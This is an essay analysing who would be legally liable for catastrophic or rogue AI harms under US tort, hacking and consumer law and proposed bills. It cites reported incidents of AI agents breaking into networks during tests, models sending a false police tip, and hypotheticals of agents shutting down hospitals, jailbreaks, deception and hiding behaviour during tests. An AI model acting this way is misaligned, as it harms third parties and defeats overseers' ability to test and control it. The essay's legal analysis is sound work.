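Insurers normally set prices from past losses. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so a car insurer can estimate next year's claims quite well. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes. In the four years since ChatGPT's release, no AI disaster has crossed the thresholds in these bills. If the chance of such a disaster were one in ten each year, four years without one would still happen about 66% of the time. If it were one in a thousand, the figure would be more than 99%. The record is therefore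 almost useless for choosing between these estimates. For a disaster costing $5 billion, a one-in-ten chance implies an average loss of $500 million a year, while a one-in-a-thousand chance implies $5 million. The record also comes from older and weaker models, so it is poor evidence about the risk from next year's models.

The thresholds reflect the same uncertainty. Legislators raised the damage threshold from $500 million to $1 billion and replaced "mass casualties" with a count of 50 or 100 people. These figures are reasonable, but nobody derived them from data on AI accidents.

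Liability is also hard to assign because one AI model can have many uses. A drug company tests a medicine for particular illnesses, but the same AI model may write advertisements, review contracts and protect a hospital network. Its developer cannot test every use in advance, and the hospital's contractor knows the use but cannot examine how the model was trained. Either might have been able to prevent the shutdown, so lawmakers who want to make one of them pay must decide whose precautions matter more. Newsom's veto touched on this problem, because SB 1047 focused mainly on the model, while the danger depends partly on where the model is used.

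Relying on one model also makes losses happen at the same time. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI shutdown costing $5 million. If the failures are independent, an insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $50 million in total, and will almost never see more than 25. If all the hospitals use the same model and a single flaw shuts it down everywhere, the average is still $50 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion about once a century. It therefore needs far more capital to cover the same average loss.

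The way an AI company's product would harm the victim is also unusual. In one version of the disaster, a stranger uses the model to make a weapon, and the developer is one of several parties whose conduct made the attack possible. A suit against the developer would resemble suits against gun makers, except that a developer who sells access over the internet can watch how people use its model and end their access. In the other version, no person chooses the harmful act. The state laws address this with a test of whether the model's conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This test identifies a disaster but doesn't settle who should be liable for it. A model has no money and no legal duty of its own, so any payment has to come from the people or companies around it.

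Finally, the loss may be far larger than the company that caused it can pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can count as "large" with little more than $50 million in revenue over three years, while the bill's threshold for property loss is about twenty times that, or $1 billion. The largest AI companies could pay for a $1 billion accident, but a pandemic could cost far more. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), estimated the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, counting lost output, deaths and damaged health. If an AI model helped someone cause an outbreak a tenth as costly, the loss would be about $1.6 trillion.

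## The case for relying on existing law and the courts

If an AI disaster happened today, courts would have to apply existing law. Some officials and lawyers think this would work well enough. In their view, courts can already use negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law to assign responsibility for what AI systems do, and judges can work out the details case by case.

### The Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over rules

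Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also said AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, agrees with Bessent that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

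The argument has some force. A regulator must decide in advance which precautions a model needs, and may choose badly when models change every few months, whereas a jury judges one accident with the evidence in front of it. A company that expects to pay for its accidents also has a reason to use what it knows about its own models, which is usually more than an agency knows. But Bessent's sentence describes a stricter rule than current law. That rule would make creators liable for whatever they built, even if they had been careful, while a victim today must usually prove carelessness or a defect.

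President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, but the officials who would do so have described a narrower role. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone in the field who broke criminal law. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". The developers whose agents broke into other organizations' networks in 2026 said the break-ins happened by accident during testing, so under Patel's approach the FBI would probably not pursue them.

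On September 29, AI executives signed at the White House safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the document makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and lists "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt. The document sets no mandatory timeline or penalty, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Victims could still cite a broken commitment in court, as they could a broken safety framework, and a consumer-protection agency might call it deception.

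Ten days later Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that they must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Anthropic had just revealed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force threatened consequences for delay but did not name any. Tort law would not penalize a late report, because it makes companies pay for harm but imposes no general duty to report an accident to the government. That duty comes from statutes like California's SB 53, and the administration has opposed such state laws.

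### Which laws could reach a rogue or misused model

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators on September 30 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough to apply time-tested liability principles" to new situations. He thought state negligence and product liability law might apply, as might federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive business practices, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. But Ohm does not think these laws are enough. He expects "a lot of confusing case law" and wants Congress to pass clearer rules, including strict liability for some harms. His testimony therefore supports the claim that a court could hold a developer responsible, but not that the result would be predictable.

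The best-known break-in of 2026 shows how these laws might apply. In July, OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and roughly 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, arguing that OpenAI should have expected that agents told to practice hacking would look for a way out, and should have isolated them better. Causation would be easier to prove than in most AI cases, since OpenAI built the agents and ran the test itself. Damage would be harder to prove, because if Hugging Face lost only staff time and business, the economic loss rule might defeat the claim, as it might for the clinics in the hospital case.

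Product liability fits this incident less well, because it applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and OpenAI was testing its own agents. It would fit the hospital shutdown better, since the contractor had rented out the agent commercially. If a criminal had misused the model, the victims could bring the same claims, but the developer could argue that it had not foreseen the crime.

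The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce consumer-protection law without waiting for a victim to come forward. It can act against a business practice as unfair if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the commission can act before anyone is hurt. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let the commission use this power against a hotel group whose poor security had allowed hackers to steal guests' card details. That precedent is useful for AI because the commission could pursue the company for its carelessness even though criminals directly caused the loss.

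The FTC has shown some interest in using its powers. Its chairman warned in September that people, rather than their tools, would answer for "rogue" AI (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*). In October the commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited in *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). But the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice unless it has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, and victims cannot sue under the FTC's statute themselves.

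State attorneys general have similar powers under their own laws, and they have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued in October want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed that request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit and the break-ins may both have contributed to that decision, since the break-ins had already put the company under pressure from Congress and the public.

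### The federal hacking law and the problem of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against breaking into computers. Prosecuting the OpenAI incidents of 2026 under it would be difficult because AI agents, rather than an employee, broke in. Ohm told the senators that the reports on the incidents would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

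The Act covers people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without authorization. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes Justice Department policy, which requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone at the companies told an agent to enter a stranger's network. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not rely on the Act as it stands for these incidents. Kiran Raj, another former department official, told Tucker that even if an agent intended something, it would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

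Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker the analogy of a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, and is responsible for failing to lock the cage. This describes negligence well, but the hacking law fits negligence badly. It is mainly for people who act deliberately, like an owner who sets the tiger on a neighbor. The Act does include an offense of recklessly damaging a computer, which sounds closer to negligence, but even then prosecutors must prove that the defendant entered the computer intentionally.

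Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, argues that the first developer whose agent broke into a network could say it had not known this was possible, but that after several incidents no developer can. Knowing about the general risk is different from knowing about a particular break-in, however, and his argument would be much stronger against a company that saw its agent inside someone else's network and let it continue. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI discovered the July break-in only days afterward. If criminal liability depends on what a developer knew, a company that watches its agents closely may face more legal danger than one that doesn't.

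Victims can also sue under the Act, but only if someone has violated it, so they face the same problem of intent. Congress expressly ruled out suits under it for negligent software design. Ohm has proposed an amendment that would let victims sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make both groups criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. Without such a change, the Act would do little for the hospital families, because nobody at the contractor meant its agent to enter other hospitals' networks. If a gang had directed the agent, the gang would have broken the law, but it might be impossible to find or have no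 money.

California's own computer-access law also covers only knowing access. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under that law in September over the Hugging Face break-in. The group wants an order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### A lawsuit to prevent a disaster

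On November 12, four other nonprofits, including the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking a much broader order. According to EconoTimes, they want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. They also want to bar the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

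Their case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" conduct in almost any kind of business, as Strickland, Newman and colleagues explain. The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs sue under this law over conduct that violates some other law. These plaintiffs rely partly on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that harms the health or property of a whole community. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their argument that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computers. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers.

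Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying there is about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also describes agents that gained access to an Australian health database and tried to hack a university's digital library. This evidence would help the plaintiffs argue that the danger is foreseeable and has already begun to cause harm.

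A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the complaint is about a future catastrophe. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' group that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits may therefore be able to show that they have the right to sue.

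The order the plaintiffs want will be harder to win. Environmental nonprofits made a similar pair of claims against Exxon Mobil over plastic waste, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of that case continue in its *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025). But plastic already litters California, while the worst harms in the AI complaint are predictions. The companies can also cite *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court said plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has permitted. They would argue that California considered catastrophic AI risk in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure. The plaintiffs could answer that requiring a company to publish a safety plan doesn't permit it to endanger people. Even so, they are asking a judge for something stricter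 than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response. The case may show whether existing law can restrain a developer before a disaster, but it will not show whether victims could be compensated, because the plaintiffs aren't seeking compensation and private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law. If the plaintiffs win, a single state judge would be setting a stricter limit on AI development than any of the main bills in Congress would, which Bessent and Sacks presumably do not want.

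### Why federal preemption matters

Relying on existing law mostly means relying on state law, which Congress can displace. Several federal AI proposals would displace some of it. They are aimed mainly at AI statutes such as SB 53, but depending on their wording, they might also override the negligence and product claims that victims would bring.

Two Supreme Court cases show how much a federal statute's wording matters. A boating statute overrode any state "law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal one. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that this phrase did not cover tort claims, so a man whose wife had been killed by a boat's propeller could sue the engine maker for not fitting a guard. A statute on medical devices overrode state "requirements". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that this word did cover tort claims, and a patient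 injured by a burst catheter lost his case because federal regulators had approved the device.

The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. That wording is fairly good for victims, because negligence law applies to people and businesses generally and so doesn't specifically regulate AI development. A suit against the hospital contractor would be even safer because it would concern deployment. The claim most at risk would be that the developer trained its model carelessly, since a verdict for the families would in effect set a standard for development. The developer would probably lose if it argued that the act barred this claim, but settling the question might take years of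 appeals.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have not yet published the full revised text, so its final wording on state law is still open. The July version would have displaced ordinary tort law in at least one way, by giving immunity to the organizations that check developers' safety frameworks. After Anthropic's own draft leaked, the company promised to rewrite its passage on state laws. The leaked wording is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic would now support on tort suits or state AI statutes.

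Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care. They had not published any text. Victims would gain a standard to cite in court if the federal duty were added to state tort law, but they would lose their current claims if it replaced state tort law and only the government could enforce it.

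Congress could prevent much of this uncertainty with a saving clause, a sentence stating that the federal law leaves ordinary tort claims alone. But such clauses don't always work. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued Honda for selling a car without an airbag. The federal car-safety statute had a saving clause, but the Supreme Court rejected the suit because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. An AI developer could make the same argument if a federal agency had deliberately let companies decide whether to require human approval before an agent carries out a large shutdown. The Trump administration's position depends heavily on how the federal law is worded, because a broad enough override would remove the lawsuits that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on.

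### The shortage of precedents

If Congress leaves tort law alone, courts would start with little case law on AI agents. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for the damage a rogue agent does or how careful its developer must be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable" under current law. His warning is most convincing when both the developer and the deployer were reasonably careful, because the victim would then have no negligence claim against either.

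The standard reply is that product liability also began with few precedents, and judges built it case by case. They could do the same for AI without waiting for a catastrophe. Courts can decide whether software is a product in a suit over a chatbot, and what a developer owes to strangers in a suit over a minor break-in. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told senators that existing liability law would work well for AI in some respects but face unusual challenges in others, which is still a fair description.

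The history also shows how slowly courts can change the law. Forty-seven years passed between *MacPherson*, which let injured people sue a manufacturer they had no contract with, and *Greenman*, which made manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Today's frontier models will be obsolete long before another 47 years pass. Courts also set precedents only by deciding cases, and companies can settle the ones they expect to lose. Google and Character.AI settled the lawsuit Megan Garcia brought against them.

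Despite the slow progress, the first victims may still have a remedy, because a court can announce a new rule and apply it to the case in front of it. William Greenman won under a rule that California had not adopted when his power tool injured him. The hospital families could win in the same way. But a developer could not have known about such a rule when it decided how carefully to test the agent.

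## The case for making AI developers strictly liable

A statute could set the liability rule before an accident happens. If developers knew they would have to pay for certain harms however careful they had been, they could plan for that when they trained and released a model. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who fears that nobody would be liable for a rogue agent, has argued for such a rule in detail, and several bills take up parts of his argument. But politicians and reporters use "strict" loosely, and some of the bills they describe as strict would still require a victim to prove recklessness or a defect.

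### Weil's argument against relying on negligence

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil starts from a gap in negligence law. When the driver of an SUV hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the developer ran the usual tests but probably not whether it should have released such a poorly understood model at all. Suppose a developer does all the standard safety work, and someone then "jailbreaks" the model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) to run an enormous internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

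In principle, a court could apply Learned Hand's inequality to the release itself and treat delay as the precaution. The hospital families would then have to show that the whole model was not worth its risk, which is much harder than showing that an approval step was missing.

This gap matters more if careful work can't make frontier models safe. Weil thinks it can't, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable model behaves as its makers intend. A company could follow every best practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. The responsible choice might be to wait for better techniques. Strict liability gives the company a financial reason to consider waiting, because it would have to pay for the harm the model causes.

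The people at risk can do little to protect themselves. A known weakness of strict liability is that victims who could help prevent an accident may take less care if someone else always pays. This hardly applies to a patient on a ventilator, though it applies somewhat more to a hospital that kept no paper backup of its drug charts.

Developers know more about their models than anyone else does. Weil agrees with Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 that regulators are badly placed to write detailed safety rules, but would not limit liability to companies whose safety plans fell short of best practices. If the developer pays in every case, it has to decide which precautions are worth their cost, including ones that no standard yet mentions. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation from a nonprofit that campaigns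 on the dangers of advanced technology, adds that victims cannot see the design and training decisions developers make inside a few laboratories. Victims who have to prove carelessness may therefore lose even when the company was careless.

### Is AI development abnormally dangerous?

Weil thinks courts could adopt strict liability without waiting for a legislature, by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Section 520 of the Second Restatement lists six factors for judges to weigh: how likely harm is, how great it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether the defendant is doing it in an unsuitable place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

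Of the Restatement's factors, the size of the possible harm applies most clearly to AI. The likelihood of that harm is disputed, but the Restatement's commentary says a comparatively slight chance can be enough if the harm would be large enough, citing a nuclear explosion. The location factor hardly applies. A court can tell a company to store dynamite outside the city, but moving a data center to the desert would not have protected the hospitals. AI's value to the community counts against strict liability, because even people who fear frontier AI usually expect large benefits from it.

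The factor about reasonable care is the most contested. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked thousands of gallons of a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. He reasoned that strict liability was for dangers that care could not remove, and that negligence law could deal with this leak because it seemed to have resulted from carelessness. The hospital shutdown may fail this test. An approval step, or an agent unable to use other people's passwords, would have prevented it, so a judge who followed Posner would require the families to prove negligence. They would have a better argument for strict liability if the agent had hidden its behavior during every test that experts knew how to run.

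Whether AI is in common use depends on which activity the court considers. Millions of people use AI models, but only a few companies train the most capable ones. Weil and the Future of Life Institute focus on training and release, which helps their case. The choice of activity matters even more under a later Restatement volume, published in 2010, which reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Value to the community is no longer a separate factor, so a court that followed the newer version could not rule for a developer simply because AI is useful.

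Overall, the common-law case is plausible but not strong, which is one reason why supporters have turned to legislation.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability alone cannot give a developer enough reason to prevent a disaster larger than it can pay for, because once damages would bankrupt it, it loses nothing more if the disaster is worse. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit patients and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. The court would add punitive damages because the accident also showed that the developer had released a system that would deceive people, and a more capable version might have waited for an opportunity to do much greater harm.

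Suppose a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the developer and its insurers can pay at most $20 billion. The average loss is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $20 million of it. Punitive damages would have to supply the other $980 million. If L is the cost of the disaster, C the most that the developer can pay, and n the number of near misses that experts expect for every disaster, the extra award in each near miss should be

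(L − C) ÷ n.

If there were 100 near misses for every disaster, a near miss would happen about once every ten years, and the developer should pay an extra $9.8 billion for each, which it could afford. If there were only ten near misses for every disaster, each award would have to be $98 billion, more than the developer could pay.

Weil acknowledges this limit. He calculates that with 1,000 "warning shots" per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with only ten, they are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks. If warning shots prove rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that some kinds of failure do produce warnings. They are weaker evidence that there would be a warning before a disaster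 caused by a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage, or by a terrorist who needs a model's help only once.

American courts would also find the proposal hard to accept. Weil would base punitive damages on the size of the risk rather than on how badly the company behaved. If the victims of a near miss had lost $5 million, punitive damages of $9.8 billion would be 1,960 times their loss, far above the ratio that the Supreme Court usually tolerates. The Court has given some weight to harm that nearly happened. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld an award of 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its target millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and most of the people an AI disaster could have harmed would be outside it.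 These limits come from the Constitution, so a state legislature could not remove them.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published two bills for state legislatures to copy. Only one, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would create strict liability in the full sense. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous, so a judge would not have to weigh the Restatement's factors. A developer would pay for all catastrophic harm that its model caused, "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent."

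Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or "significant disruption of critical infrastructure". The harm can come from one event or add up over twelve months. Sixty deaths would not meet the threshold for the hospital families, but a three-day shutdown across four states would probably count as a disruption of infrastructure. The bill sets no minimum size for such a disruption, so courts would have to decide how serious an outage must be.

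Anyone who suffered catastrophic harm could sue, alone or as part of a class action, and so could the state attorney general. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the model caused the harm but not that anyone had been careless. A developer could argue that the harm fell below the threshold or that its own contribution was too remote, but not that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Clinics that had lost only income would have a new argument because the bill treats the disruption itself as a harm, although it does not explicitly let them recover lost business.

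The ARCH Act would put all of this new liability on frontier developers. The contractor that built the hospital agent would be exempt from claims under the act, though the families could still sue it for negligence. The bill would also void any contract term that required the contractor to repay the developer. The institute's reason is that developers use their bargaining power to push responsibility onto small companies that cannot test or fix the underlying model. That makes sense when the model is at fault, but if the contractor gave the agent access to a server full of passwords against the developer's advice, the developer would pay for a mistake that the contractor could have avoided more easily.

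The act also lacks a feature that Weil considers essential, which is liability for accidents that reveal the risk of a much larger one. Under the act, a developer would owe nothing for an accident that killed 20 people, even if it showed that the next one could kill 20,000. Weil criticized Anthropic for proposing liability only after an actual catastrophe. The ARCH Act keeps that condition, though it drops Anthropic's other one, that the company fell short of best practices.

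The second bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would cover ordinary injuries as well as disasters. It would settle whether AI is a product by declaring frontier models products and their developers manufacturers. Anyone with a product claim under the state's existing law could sue, but would have to prove a defect. The developer, the distributor and the deployer could each be liable for the whole loss if its own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm.

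Judges would consider whether the developer tested the model properly, protected it against misuse and gave people a real ability to stop it. A shutdown button would not be enough if nobody could press it in time. That would help the families if, for example, the agent took four seconds to disable a ward and the contractor's on-call engineer took ten minutes to log in. The developer would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The developer could escape liability by proving that someone else altered the model in a way it could not have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) would not count as such an alteration.

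### The AI LEAD Act's four claims

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), Durbin and Hawley's product liability bill, would let people sue in federal court over nearly any software that uses machine learning or statistical methods to make predictions or take actions. It would cover a small company's sales-forecasting tool as well as a frontier model. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* quotes Durbin presenting the bill as a way to protect children and adults from badly designed chatbots, and the bill's definition of harm accordingly includes emotional distress.

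A plaintiff could win by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly, was careless in its instructions or warnings, broke a specific promise about the product, or sold it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Only the last claim is one of strict liability, and as under Section 402A, the victim would still have to prove a defect, which the ARCH Act does not require.

To prove that a design was defective, the bill generally requires plaintiffs to show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill ties this requirement to the negligence claim, so courts would have to decide whether it also applies to strict liability claims. A separate provision would let a court infer a defect from the accident itself, much as the California court inferred negligence from the exploding bottle in *Escola*. The families could argue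 that a security agent would not normally shut down a third party's hospital unless the agent was defective.

The act's definition of harm includes financial injury, which could exempt some AI cases from the economic loss rule. But the act lists only individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general as able to sue. A doctor who lost three days' income might have a claim, but the company that owned the clinic might not.

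A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The court would dismiss the claims against any other deployer as long as the developer was in the case and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place. Developers could defend themselves by showing that an unauthorized modification was the sole cause of the harm. Compliance with safety regulations would count in their favor but would not guarantee that they won.

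Leake Andersson traces part of the act to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. That may help explain why the act stays so close to ordinary product law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, the act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened before then. The bill has been with the committee since September 2025.

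### Bills about the behavior of agents

Weil worked with legislators in Rhode Island and New York on another form of strict liability, which deals with his worry about acts that would be crimes if a person did them. Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025, would apply when a model injures someone who is not a user by doing something that would be negligent or deliberately wrongful in a human adult. The developer would have to pay, however careful it had been, if the user neither intended the model's conduct nor could reasonably have foreseen it.

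A human employee who did what the hospital agent did would be liable, so the developer would be too, unless the contractor should have foreseen it. The bill is narrower than the ARCH Act because it leaves out deliberate misuse by criminals, but broader because a single victim could sue, without the ARCH Act's threshold of 100 deaths. The New York bill has the same aim, and neither has become law. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes other bills, in New York, Illinois and elsewhere, that take the more conventional approach of treating AI as a product that can be defective.

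In response to the break-ins of 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a proposal about hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on September 29. The next day, Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on rogue agents. He said that an agent is a product, and that its makers should be responsible if they build it recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank.

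Hawley's bill would not make developers strictly liable, although Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, described him as pushing for "strict developer liability". Roll Call reported that the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness means ignoring a known serious risk, and it is harder to prove than negligence. According to a Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, developers would be liable if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. That standard is tougher on developers and close to ordinary negligence. A developer that had taken proper precautions would not be liable under either version.

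The bill would amend the federal hacking law, which counts repair costs and revenue lost while a system was down as part of a victim's losses. Hospitals whose networks the agent entered could therefore claim money that the economic loss rule might deny them in tort. Federal and state attorneys general could also bring cases, and Murphy said executives could go to prison. It is unusual to threaten prison over something a person merely should have known, and Congress might well raise the standard for criminal liability. Graham said the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse reported only that they planned to.

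Paul Ohm's testimony went further than Hawley's bill. He recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. A strict liability bill would need more support than senators showed at the hearing. Most of the Republicans on the panel had other concerns. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, and Ashley Moody asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. The Democrats talked mainly about mandatory safety standards.

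A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service), which comes closer to what Ohm wants. Stanciuc reported that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. The proposal would therefore help the hospital families, who would no longer have to prove carelessness. Trahan issued it as a discussion draft to collect comments, and the defenses it allows could change before she introduces a bill.

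| Proposal | What a victim must prove | Who could sue | Main defenses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | The model caused a catastrophic harm | Anyone who suffered the harm; the state attorney general | Harm too small; developer's role too remote | Model bill for states |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | A defect that caused harm | Anyone with a product claim under state law | No defect; an unforeseeable alteration by someone else | Model bill for states |
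| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Individuals, classes, attorneys general | No defect or carelessness; an unauthorized modification | In a Senate committee |
| Rhode Island S 358 | The model did what would be wrongful in a person | Injured people who were not users | The user intended or could have foreseen it | Not passed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Recklessness, or a lack of reasonable safeguards (accounts differ) | Hacking victims; attorneys general | Proper precautions | Announced in September; not law |
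| CLAIM Act | An agent caused the harm | People harmed by agents, including third parties | Not settled, but reasonable care is not one | Discussion draft |

### Electricity or dynamite

A frontier model has thousands of uses, most of them harmless, and in that respect it is more like electricity than dynamite, which has only a few uses, all of them dangerous. Courts have generally refused to impose strict liability for power lines. The commentary to the 2010 Restatement volume explains that electricity is in common use even though only one company may supply it, because its wires reach almost every building. An AI developer could make the same argument. Eastland reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are giving agents a growing range of work. The more businesses and households depend on AI, the harder it is to claim that it is an unusual activity, even if only five companies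 train the models.

Supporters can reply that engineers understand electricity. They know how to insulate a wire and can calculate what happens if it breaks, so careful work removes most of the danger. According to Weil, no comparable knowledge exists for frontier models. Supporters can also point out that the ARCH Act imposes strict liability only when a model causes a catastrophe, which leaves ordinary uses of AI unaffected. But under the common law, strict liability depends on how dangerous an activity is before anything has gone wrong, so a legislature that looks only at the outcome is creating a new rule.

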